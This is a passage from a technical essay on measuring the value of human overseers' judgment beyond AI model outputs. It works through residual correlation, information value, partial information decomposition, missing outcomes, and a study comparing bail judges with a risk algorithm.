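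Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every model on these films. They do when measured by correlation, but they hardly reduce the number of errors. Compared with the models, the first radiologist raises 18 fewer false alarms but misses 17 more cases, and the second makes nine more errors overall. Whether a hospital should let them overrule the models depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Results for two other conditions, pleural effusion and consolidation, were similar for at least two of the three radiologists. The remaining two conditions had too little data to tell.

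The yes-or-no answers may make the models look less capable than they are. Classifiers of this kind usually compute a probability and compare it with a threshold, so films at 0.51 and 0.99 can get the same answer. The probabilities might have separated some of the 42 films from the rest, and a company that has its models' probabilities should group cases by them. The truth label is another weakness because it also came from radiologists. If radiologists share a habit of dismissing certain shadows, the three will agree with the five regardless of the lung's actual condition, and C will be too high.

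In a second experiment in the same paper, whether people had private information depends on what counts as X. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. The models received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. One predictor, which no regression tree of up to five levels could improve much, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. The guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that the predictor scored alike. This means the guessers had private information if X is the 33 features, but they may only have interpreted the photograph better if X is the photograph itself.

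### Newer models as baselines

The eight X-ray models come from a 2021 study, and a current model might well separate the 42 films from the others. More recent work doesn't test this directly but suggests that models still don't extract all the information in an image. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, which take both images and text. The models were adequate at coarse lesion detection, but their accuracy fell steeply on harder tasks such as judging a lesion's outline.

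*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of questions, and it classifies some systems as not using the image. An old model that uses the image is a better baseline than a new one that does not, because with the new one everything visible in the image will count as the radiologist's contribution. An analyst can test whether a model uses the image by substituting another patient's and seeing whether the model's answers change.

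A model's performance can also be overstated. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models that detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, owe part of their performance to films that already show a chest drain. Performance fell when the researchers compared patients with similar clinical context. A baseline that recognises drains predicts the outcome well across all patients, which leaves the radiologist little to add. But patients with a drain are already being treated, so the radiologist's C among patients without one is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know what she would catch.

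### What a written checklist leaves out

Companies often give written guidelines to people who review text, and may hope that a language model can apply the guidelines instead. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of human judgment such guidelines could capture. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments people made during ordinary work or reading, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke. They trained three models to predict these judgments for each of 42 tasks in seven fields.

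| Model | What it receives | Example for short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Scores from computer programs | Paragraph structure |
| Articulable | The same, plus a language model's ratings on criteria stated in words | Whether the rhythm holds when read aloud |
| Full | The text itself, plus the criterion scores | The story |

The gap between the second and third models may reflect tacit judgment, which people share but cannot put into words. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the articulable model reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the articulable criteria captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 improvement over chance, or 57%.

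In software, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference, although the gap in individual software and mathematics tasks could exceed 25%. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%. Surprisingly, although programs did poorly at predicting which jokes people liked, criteria such as misdirection, rated by a language model, captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on Reddit jokes.

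A gap could simply mean that nobody had found the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues therefore ran several automated searches for criteria and estimated what further searching would add:

value still to be found ≈ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new, further rounds would add only about 0.001. The estimate assumes that searches find valuable criteria early. Also, no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

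The full model may also use features unrelated to quality, such as the time of a post. Correcting for up to 70 such features lowered its AUC on the Reddit stories from 0.79 towards a limit of 0.73. Spangher and colleagues estimated the gap for this task at 34% to 43% of predictable preference. Using their estimated limits for both models (0.668 and 0.73) would reduce the gap to 27%, so its size depends heavily on which features the analyst considers spurious.

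Random noise cannot explain the gap, because the full model predicts judgments on texts it was not trained on, and noise in those judgments would be unpredictable. Spangher and colleagues interpret the gap as tacit knowledge because they ruled out alternatives, but they do not claim to have shown this. They also did not separate shared preferences from differences between individual raters, which would require knowing who made each judgment. They had that information only for peer review.

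When used to measure an overseer, the full model is a step-1 model that predicts H from X, so the "tacit" component is part of Ĥ. The overseer's residual is in a fourth component, made up of noise and personal preference, which the study does not examine. The tacit component is closer to what a company would lose by replacing a reviewer with a checklist, and a model trained on her past decisions might keep much of it. The study also cannot show whether the judgments were right, because its only outcome is the preference itself.

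### Removing the expert's view from a model

Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, study the reverse of an overseer's residual, namely what a model extracts from raw data beyond the features that experts consider relevant. Their method has four steps:

1. One neural network converts the raw input, such as a photograph of skin, into an embedding. Another does the same for the expert view, such as dermatologists' notes on which features are visible.
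2. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of the first embedding and the weighted sum of the second that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on.
3. The method deletes from the raw embedding every direction whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold, and keeps the rest.
4. A final network predicts the outcome from the expert view and what remains of the raw embedding. If this beats the expert view alone, the raw data contain something the experts' features do not.

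The threshold accounts for imprecise notes. Suppose the expert view contains a noisy copy of a feature, correlated with the original at 0.7. An ordinary residual, which subtracts what the notes predict, would leave 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the feature's variance recoverable, and the model would appear to have found something the expert overlooked. Deleting every direction that correlates with the notes at all would avoid this, but would also delete useful features that the notes reflect only faintly, say at 0.3. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first feature and keeps the fainter ones.

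The results were mixed. Adding the remainder of the full health record to a selected set of psychiatric codes raised the AUC for predicting which patients would drop out of antidepressant treatment by 0.02 to 0.05 at three hospitals that had supplied no training data. For coronary angiograms, X-ray images of the heart's arteries, adding the remainder of the image gave no clear gain over an outline of the vessels. For skin lesions, the remainder improved predictions on the original dataset but worsened them on an outside one.

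Tello Ayala and colleagues warn that what remains may include spurious shortcuts or hidden confounding. A baseline that relies on shortcuts makes the overseer's residual too small. The shortcuts may fail on data from a new hospital, and the overseer's judgment will then add more than the original analysis suggested. The method also removes only linear overlap, so a more flexible model can often recover the deleted features.

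### Measuring against a dated model

Since the residual depends on the model, an analyst should fix the class of models before looking at the results and report the model's version and date with every C. The comparison should be described specifically, as in "against a model released in March, given the full recording and fine-tuned on 20,000 calls", rather than as "beyond what AI can detect". The cases should date from after the model's training cutoff, because a model that has already seen a public case and its outcome will make the residual too small.

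The analyst also needs to know how much of the overseer's judgment any model could predict. Suppose the reviewer judges 200 recorded calls twice, several weeks apart and without being told, and her two sets of judgments correlate at 0.60. About 60% of the variance in her judgments is then stable and 40% is noise. If she used only the recordings, no model of them can explain more than 60% on held-out calls. (With 200 calls, this ceiling is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. If she remembers some of the calls, it will be too high.)

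If the best current model explains 45%, a better one could explain up to 15 points more. Her residual consists of those 15 points and 40 points of noise. If the noise is unrelated to the outcome, C cannot exceed √(15/55) = 0.52. An observed C of 0.13 would then correspond to 0.25 for a reviewer with the same opinions and no noise.

Agreement between two reviewers is a poor substitute for repeated judgments by the same reviewer. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, the two radiologists gave the same answer on 111 of 150 films, a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Each radiologist may still have been quite consistent while reading films differently from the other. Using their agreement as the ceiling would then treat a stable difference of opinion as noise.

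When a stronger model appears, the analyst should refit both baselines and recompute C on the same cases, using the reviewer's existing judgments. If C falls from 0.13 to 0.05, the new model picks up much of what the reviewer was hearing in the recordings. If C stays about the same through several generations of models, she may know something the recordings lack, perhaps because she spoke to the same customers last month. Her verdicts may also have influenced the outcome labels.

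## Valuing the overseer's information in decisions

A residual correlation tells a company that its reviewer's judgment contains something the models miss, but not what that is worth. To find out, the company has to state what each kind of mistake costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this worth as the agent-complementary information value. For an overseer it is

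value of H = R(A, H) − R(A)

R(A) is the highest expected payoff achievable with the AI output alone, and R(A, H) is the highest achievable with the overseer's judgment as well. The difference, R(A, H) − R(A), is v(H | A) with payoffs in place of the losses that Amin and colleagues use. Replacing A with X gives the value of what the overseer contributes beyond the whole file. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) also describes this measure.

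### One hundred payments with the same score

Of 100 transactions with the same AI score, 20 are harmful. Releasing a harmful one costs 10, and stopping a harmless one costs 3. With the score alone, the company has to treat all 100 alike. Stopping them all would cost 80 × 3 = 240 and releasing them all would cost 20 × 10 = 200, so it releases them.

The reviewer flags 30 transactions, 12 of them harmful. Stopping those 30 costs 18 × 3 = 54, and releasing the other 70 costs 8 × 10 = 80. The total is 134, so her flags are worth 200 − 134 = 66.

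If a wrongful stop costs 8 instead of 3, stopping the flagged transactions costs 144 and releasing them costs 120. The company should then release everything, so the flags are worth nothing, even though their residual correlation with harm is 0.33 in both cases.

| Cost of a wrongful stop | Lowest cost without the flags | Lowest cost with the flags | Value of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 (stop all) | 80 (stop all) | 0 |
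| 2 | 160 (stop all) | 116 (stop flagged) | 44 |
| 2.5 | 200 (either) | 125 (stop flagged) | 75 |
| 3 | 200 (release all) | 134 (stop flagged) | 66 |
| 5 | 200 (release all) | 170 (stop flagged) | 30 |
| 8 | 200 (release all) | 200 (release all) | 0 |

The flags are worth most at 2.5, where the company would have no reason to prefer stopping or releasing without them. At the top and bottom of the table, one kind of mistake matters so little that her opinion never changes the decision.

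Guo and colleagues also define a value for a single judgment. When a wrongful stop costs 3, each flag is worth 2.2 on average, and a judgment not to flag is worth nothing because the company would have released that payment anyway. When a wrongful stop costs 2, the company would otherwise stop every payment, so the entire value of 44 comes from the payments she does not flag.

### Estimating the value from records

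With real data, nobody knows R(A) or R(A, H) exactly. Guo and colleagues estimate the difference in four steps:

1. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from A and another that predicts it from A and H.
2. For each case, use each model's predicted probability to choose the decision with the best expected payoff.
3. Work out what each of the two decisions would have paid, given the actual outcome, and subtract.
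4. Average the differences over all cases.

The predictions must be for held-out cases, because otherwise even a reviewer who flags at random will usually appear to be worth something.

The predictions must also be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability turn out to be harmful. The break-even probability is 3/13, or about 23%. If the model that uses only the score gives the 100 transactions a 30% probability of harm when the true rate is 20%, step 2 stops them all at a cost of 240, and the flags seem to be worth 106 instead of 66. If the model that uses both inputs gives the flagged transactions a 20% probability when the true rate is 40%, step 2 releases them and the flags seem worthless.

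Guo and colleagues prove that if the model with both inputs is miscalibrated, the estimate can fall by at most twice the payoff range times the average calibration error. With payoffs between −10 and 0 and an average error of 0.02, that is 0.4 per transaction, or 40 per 100. This worst case is large compared with 66. The bound does not cover a miscalibrated baseline, which can make the reviewer look more valuable than they are.

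The estimated value also depends on the type of model used. Guo and colleagues estimated the value of a set of chest X-rays with three types of model and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

Estimating the value of a judgment also takes more data than showing that it is related to the outcome. A correlation of 0.33 in 100 cases is more than three times what chance typically produces. But the 95% confidence interval for the value of the flags runs from about −5 to 137 per 100 transactions, because most of that value comes from 12 transactions. With 1,000 transactions and the same rates, the interval would be about 44 to 88 per 100.

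### When nobody agrees on the costs

The fraud team and the customer service team may never agree on what a wrongful stop costs, so Guo and colleagues repeat the calculation for every possible break-even probability. Each one corresponds to a V-shaped scoring rule, a payoff function whose best expected payoff rises as a person's belief moves away from the break-even point in either direction. The payoff in any decision about a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these payoffs. So if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every break-even point, it is worth at least as much in every such decision. Statisticians then call the first signal Blackwell more informative than the second.

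Often neither signal passes this test. Suppose a second reviewer flags only 10 of the 100 transactions, of which 7 are harmful. When a wrongful stop costs 3, her flags are worth 61, slightly less than the first reviewer's 66. When it costs 8, her flags are worth 46 and the first reviewer's are worth nothing. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) concludes that in such cases no ranking holds in every context, because a signal's practical value depends on the threshold for acting. The reversal here may come partly from the use of flags, which fix a single cut-off. If the first reviewer had recorded probabilities, the company could act only on her strongest suspicions when wrongful stops are expensive.

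### X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The outcome was cardiac dysfunction, as determined by two blood tests. Five image models trained on 12,228 X-rays supplied A. For H, a rule-based program reduced the radiologists' written reports to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". On 12,229 other X-rays, every model added at least 20% of the total available value beyond what the reports provided. More important for oversight, the reports also added value to every model.

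A blood test is a better standard of truth here than other radiologists' opinions. But a three-way label discards most of a radiologist's report, so the radiologists' information may be worth more than estimated. They may also have known why a doctor ordered the film, and if so, some of their contribution came from that knowledge rather than the image.

VisionTransformer was worth more than the other four models at every break-even point tested, in steps of 0.01, so a hospital could choose it without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

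The second application used an existing experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then after seeing the prediction of an AI model with about 65% accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured the value of each set of judgments against the combined value of all judgments, AI predictions and seven hand-labelled video features.

| Source | Share of the total value |
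|---|---|
| AI predictions | about 65% |
| People's first judgments | about 15% |
| People's judgments after seeing the AI prediction | about 30% |

These shares assume ideal use of each source, so people's poor calibration cannot explain the drop from 65% to 30%. Much of the information in the AI predictions could not be recovered from people's final answers. The shares also don't show how much people added to the AI, because some or all of their 15% may already be in its predictions. Their contribution could be from 0 to 35% of the total.

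The hand-labelled features suggest which information people and the AI model used. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments more than the AI predictions, while knowing whether the video showed a person with dark skin would have improved the AI predictions more. Guo and colleagues infer that the AI model relied more on information associated with flickering and people relied more on information associated with skin colour. An organisation might not want its overseers to use information associated with skin colour, even if it helps to predict the outcome.

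### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested whether a higher information value leads to better decisions by asking 421 people in the United States to estimate house prices. Each person priced 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI prediction. The researchers disguised two of the features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them.

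One AI model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, while the other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost equal, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-feature model had nearly twice the information value beyond people's own estimates (6.5 versus 3.7, in hundreds of millions of squared dollars).

Some participants also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which lists how much each feature changed the prediction. Others saw SHAP with highlights on the features that accounted for what the prediction added to human estimates. The table shows by how many percentage points the AI prediction reduced people's average error.

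| AI model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Averaged over the explanations, the six-feature model reduced errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature model by 5.96. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests), and without highlighting, the four-feature model reduced errors slightly more. The experiment therefore does not show that people benefit more from a model with more potential to help them.

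Highlighting helped people use the six-feature model (p = 0.002 compared with SHAP alone, p = 0.010 compared with no explanation). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat all 5,052 revised estimates as independent even though each person made 12. Guo and colleagues built the complementary information into the task and describe the study as a proof of concept. The study also measures what AI adds to people, so it supports the method more than any claim about overseers.

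### Why the value is an upper bound

The value of H is the most anyone could gain by adding the overseer's judgment to the best use of the AI output. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of data from 1,088 people on four yes-or-no tasks suggests that the actual gain can fall short of this maximum. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI model's confidence level.

| Task | Value of the AI output beyond people's judgments | Actual fall in mean squared error |
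|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The actual improvements were 12% to 37% of the estimated values. Guo and colleagues say the estimated value predicts the improvement, but the cities task had the lowest estimated value and improved more than the census task.

If a company was using its scores badly, hiring a reviewer can save it more than the value of H. If it had been stopping all 100 transactions at a cost of 240, following her flags would save 106, but it could have saved 40 of that without her by releasing everything. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a related benchmark that compares an ideal decision-maker who has both the human and the AI predictions with one who must always follow the same source. This benchmark requires human and AI decisions made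 independently on representative cases.

Even a perfectly rational decision-maker may fall short, because ideal use requires knowing how A and H jointly relate to the outcome. Byun and Wilder study someone who is unsure how good a second opinion is and wants a rule that cannot make predictions worse. They start with a human who considers AI advice, but the mathematics also works for a company that trusts a calibrated AI prediction and considers giving some weight to a new reviewer. With normally distributed errors and squared-error loss, a safe improvement exists only if

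highest plausible covariance of their errors < (1 − R²) × lowest plausible covariance of H with Y

where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the AI output explains. If R² is 0.5 and her judgment has a covariance of at least 0.2 with the outcome, the covariance of the errors must be below 0.1. If R² is 0.9, it must be below 0.02. The better the AI system, the less her mistakes can resemble its mistakes before the company can safely give her any weight.

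Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Prompting the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. A company with a long record of outcomes can estimate directly how much weight to give a reviewer's judgment, so this problem mostly affects new reviewers and new versions of the AI system.

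### The overlap coefficient

Amin and colleagues model shared evidence as a pool of equally reliable, noisy cues about a normally distributed outcome. A person averages her cues, and the AI system averages its own. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has, and it determines how much the AI output can add to her knowledge.

To value an overseer, the analyst needs the share of her cues that the AI system already has:

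λ_H = shared cues / overseer's cues = Cov(A, H | Y) / Var(A | Y)

Subtracting λ_H × A from her judgment leaves the part that is new. Its precision, the inverse of its noise variance after rescaling, is

τ_new = (1 − λ_H)² / (1/τ_H − λ_H²/τ_A)

where τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the two original signals. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, her judgment reduces the mean squared error by

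1/(τ₀ + τ_A) − 1/(τ₀ + τ_A + τ_new)

Suppose τ₀ is 1 and each cue has a precision of 0.1. The AI system has 40 cues, which reduce the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2, and the reviewer has 10 cues.

| Reviewer's cues that the AI system also has | λ_H | τ_new | Further reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.010 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

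Sharing half her cues with the AI removes about 70% of her value. The AI output averages 40 cues, so the company cannot use it to subtract exactly the five she shares, and what remains of them acts as noise. If she reported only what her five new cues suggested, the reduction would be 0.018 instead of 0.010. This is a reason to have reviewers record what they learned on the phone separately from their overall verdict.

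Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, if better systems draw more cues at random from the same accessible pool. Under the same condition, λ_H changes. Suppose AI systems can access 100 cues, including 8 of the reviewer's 10. A system that uses 40 of them will share 3.2 with her on average, and one that uses all 100 will share 8. She has 8% of the system's cues in both cases, but the share of her cues that the system has rises from 32% to 80%. The system cannot use her other two cues unless someone starts recording them.

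### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Amin and colleagues use the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 to show how two weak signals can be strong when combined. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, neither source has any value without the other.

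Partial information decomposition describes how sources of information combine. It starts from mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, usually measured in bits. It divides the information that A and H together provide about Y into redundant information, which both contain; unique information, which only one contains; and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together.

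*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which two sources provide unique, redundant and synergistic information about an outcome made of three independent bits. The first bit is unique because only one source contains it, and the second is redundant because both do. The third is synergistic because it is encrypted, with the scrambled bit in one source and the key in the other, so recovering it requires both.

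In symbols, with I for mutual information:

I(Y; A) = redundant + unique to A

I(Y; H) = redundant + unique to H

I(Y; A, H) = redundant + unique to A + unique to H + synergistic

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that H adds its unique information plus the synergistic information. When the payoff is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, this sum equals the value of H.

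An overseer's contribution can consist entirely of synergy. Suppose A records whether a payment comes from abroad, H is the reviewer's finding on whether the customer is abroad, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the two differ. Assume all four combinations of A and H are equally common.

| A: payment from abroad | H: customer abroad | Y: fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
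| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Half of the payments from abroad and half of the others are fraudulent, so knowing only whether a payment came from abroad (A) doesn't help predict fraud (Y). Nor does knowing only the overseer's information (H). Together, A and H determine Y exactly, so the full bit of information they provide about Y is synergistic. A linear baseline predicts a 50% chance of fraud for every payment, and its residuals are uncorrelated with H because H is unrelated to Y unless A is known.

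The information value does detect her contribution. With costs of 10 and 3, the best policy without H is to stop every payment, which costs 150 per 100 payments. With both signals the cost is zero, so H is worth 150. But the estimate will be zero unless the model in step 1 allows A and H to interact.

### Who gets the credit

A is also worth 150 by the same subtraction, although only 150 is available in total. Both papers by Guo and colleagues divide joint contributions with the Shapley value, which averages what each source adds across every order in which someone could receive them. Here each source gets 75. This division is a convention, since losing either source would cost the company the full 150.

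Partial information decomposition has four unknown quantities but only three equations, so it does not give a unique answer. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers have to choose a definition for one of the quantities, and that some requirements behind the competing definitions are incompatible.

The choice of redundancy definition can leave an overseer with no unique information. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(Y; A) and I(Y; H), so the less informative source never has any unique information. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order*, derives the same result from Blackwell's ordering when the outcome is a single normally distributed quantity. This is because a noisier copy of the stronger source would be just as useful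 as the weaker source to someone who had only one of the two.

In the earlier linear example, the file explained 50% of the outcome's variance, and adding the reviewer's judgment raised this to 52.5%. If all the variables are normally distributed, her judgment adds 0.037 bits of information about the outcome. Under both definitions, all of this information is synergistic and none is unique to her, even though it comes from private information that is independent of the file.

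The two definitions disagree when the outcome has several parts. Kolchinsky considers an outcome with two independent features, each measured with noise by a different source. The sources have nothing in common, and the Blackwell definition treats everything each one reveals as unique to it. Under the smaller-of-the-two definition, all of that information is redundant. A report that a reviewer supplies "no unique information" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which definition it uses.

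Riedl and Rosas count knowledge as synergistic when a person has it but expresses it only after interacting with an AI system, because it is absent from the person's unaided answers. For example, a reviewer might remember a merchant's history only when a high score prompts her. If she had written down everything she knew about the merchant before seeing the score, the same memory could have counted as unique to her. The classification depends on what the company recorded as H, but the company would lose the memory either way if she left.

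A company deciding whether to keep a reviewer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because without her it would lose both the unique and the synergistic information. The distinction matters more if she is supposed to take over when the AI system fails. She would still have her redundant and unique information then, but not the synergistic information. In the example with payments from abroad, she could not identify any fraud during an outage unless she could find out where the payments came from.

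## Handling outcomes that are missing or changed by the overseer

The value of a reviewer's flags was easy to calculate when the company knew which payments were harmful, including the ones she had stopped. Often the company will not know whether a stopped payment was harmful, because no money moves and nobody files a complaint. It then has selective outcomes, meaning it observes the outcome only for cases decided one way.

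Stopping a case can also change its outcome. The decision may prevent a customer from losing money or a defendant from committing another crime, because those outcomes are still undetermined when the overseer decides. A reviewer who stops a payment can't change whether it is fraudulent, since that was settled before she opened the file, but she may keep anyone from finding out.

In both situations, it helps to define the outcome as what would happen if the case went ahead. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the baseline potential outcome, Y(0). Y(1) is what would happen if the overseer stopped the case. We can observe only Y(0) when a case goes ahead and at most Y(1) when it is stopped.

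### Two overseers whose records mislead

An overseer's decision can predict the outcome quite well even when she knows nothing beyond the recorded inputs, because the decision itself changes the outcome. Suppose 1,000 cases have identical recorded inputs, and each has a 30% risk of a bad outcome if it goes ahead and a 10% risk if it is stopped. If the overseer stops half of them at random, bad outcomes will follow about 10% of the stopped cases and 30% of the released ones.

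Now suppose that half the cases carry a 50% risk and the other half 10%, and that nothing on file distinguishes them. A second overseer stops exactly the risky half, which again cuts their risk to 10%. Bad outcomes then follow 10% of both the stopped and the released cases, so her decision doesn't predict the outcome even though she sorted the cases perfectly.

| | Stops at random | Stops the risky half |
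|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes among 500 stopped cases | 50 | 50 |
| Bad outcomes among 500 released cases | 150 | 50 |
| Correlation of stopping with the recorded outcome | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation of stopping with Y(0) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Bad outcomes prevented | 100 | 200 |

Testing conditional independence on the recorded outcomes would therefore lead an analyst to credit the wrong overseer with information. The analyst might even conclude from the negative sign in the first column that this overseer's hunches are reliably wrong. If stopping raised the risk, as an unnecessary operation might, the correlation would be positive and she would look skilled. Using Y(0) instead of the recorded outcome gives the right answer for both overseers, but half the values of Y(0) are missing.

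Y(0) also doesn't show whether stopping a case would prevent harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an earlier framework that divides cases into preventable ones, which go wrong only if released; risky ones, which go wrong either way; and safe ones, which turn out fine either way. If stopping never causes harm, the first overseer's 1,000 cases consist of 200 preventable, 100 risky and 700 safe ones. Judged by Y(0), stopping a risky case counts as correct even though the case goes wrong anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues accept this limitation because telling preventable cases from risky ones requires stronger assumptions.

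### What released cases can show on their own

Missing outcomes also distort the baseline. If the company fits its model only on cases that the second overseer released, the model will predict a risk of 10% for every case, although the average risk without her would be 30%. The prediction already reflects her sorting, so someone who relied on it might conclude that nobody needs to review these cases.

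Still, an analyst can sometimes detect private information without any outcomes for stopped cases, if the reviewer recorded a probability and not just a verdict. In the earlier example, the reviewer marked 150 of 1,000 identical payments and released the other 850, of which 55 were fraudulent. If she had noted slight doubts about 100 of those 850, and 15 of these 100 turned out to be fraudulent compared with 40 of the other 750, her doubts would have separated a 15% group from a 5% group.

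Selection cannot create this difference if her release decisions depended only on the recorded inputs, her own judgment and chance. If her judgment contained no information about fraud, it would contain none among the released payments either. The comparison fails if someone else with private information also influenced which payments were released, such as a supervisor who stopped some that she would have released. It also misses whatever she knew about the 150 payments she stopped, and most of her information was probably about those.

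### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

To measure what an overseer adds to the AI output, the analyst has to know what would have happened in cases that the AI system would have released but the overseer stopped. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. They show misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime, only for released defendants.

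Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. Some of these overrides may only reflect a different view of how many people to release, which says nothing about who is good at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Both rates are shares of released defendants. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the judge's rate is compared with the rate for the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. The difference is zero for a judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different release threshold, and negative for a judge who ranks defendants better than the algorithm does.

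The data include the judge's own misconduct rate but not the algorithm's, because judges detained some of the defendants the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing rate by comparing judges with one another, which works because the court's shift system assigned cases almost at random among judges working at the same time. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) had earlier used such assignment in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* to estimate average misconduct risk by race.

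The same method would work for a payments company. Suppose four reviewers receive payments at random. They release 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of them, and 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% of what they release turns out to be fraudulent. The fraud rate rises one point for every five-point rise in the release rate, so a line through the four reviewers' results reaches 10% at a release rate of 100%. The company can then estimate that 10% of all payments are fraudulent without learning whether any stopped payment was. Of every 100 payments, the strictest reviewer releases 80, containing 4.8 frauds. The other 5.2 of the estimated 10 frauds must be among the 20 she stopped, a fraud rate of 26%.

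To get the algorithm's rate, the company repeats the exercise with only the payments that score below a cutoff. If letting through the lowest-scoring 80% of payments would give a fraud rate of 5%, the strictest reviewer, at 6%, does one point worse than the score alone.

Angelova and colleagues did this for a range of cutoffs. They found that judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5) at the judges' existing release rates. After adjusting for sampling error, they estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also compare judges with a rule that releases defendants at random. Under that rule, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be 14.7% however many were released, and 69% of judges did worse than the rule.

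Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The journal abstract keeps the 90% figure and the earlier wording that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points, the 69% and the other detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

### How firm the figures are

The result against the algorithm is much sturdier than the result against chance, as the study's robustness checks show.

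| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved extrapolation in place of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for when the hearing took place | 97% | 41% |
| Only missed court dates count as misconduct | 76% | 20% |
| Only new arrests count as misconduct | 89% | 84% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

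Doing worse than random release means that the people a judge detained would have behaved better than the people the judge released. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the extrapolation. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which makes 13.2 cases per 100 defendants. If releasing everybody would produce 14.7, the 17 detained defendants would add only 1.5, a rate of about 9%. With the curved extrapolation, which puts the total at 13.5, their rate would be about 2%. (The calculation is rough because the extrapolations adjust for the time of the hearing and the raw rates do not.)

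A rate of 2% is hard to believe, because the algorithm had recommended detention for about 42% of the detained defendants, and 29% of the defendants whom judges released against such a recommendation committed misconduct. The true average risk is therefore probably higher than the curved extrapolation suggests, and perhaps higher than 14.7%. A higher average risk would mean that fewer judges did worse than random.

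The comparison with the algorithm needs less extrapolation. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released every defendant, so the line barely has to extend beyond the data. Angelova and colleagues also tried extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and allowed the misconduct rate among the remaining defendants to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Under those assumptions, 87% to 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

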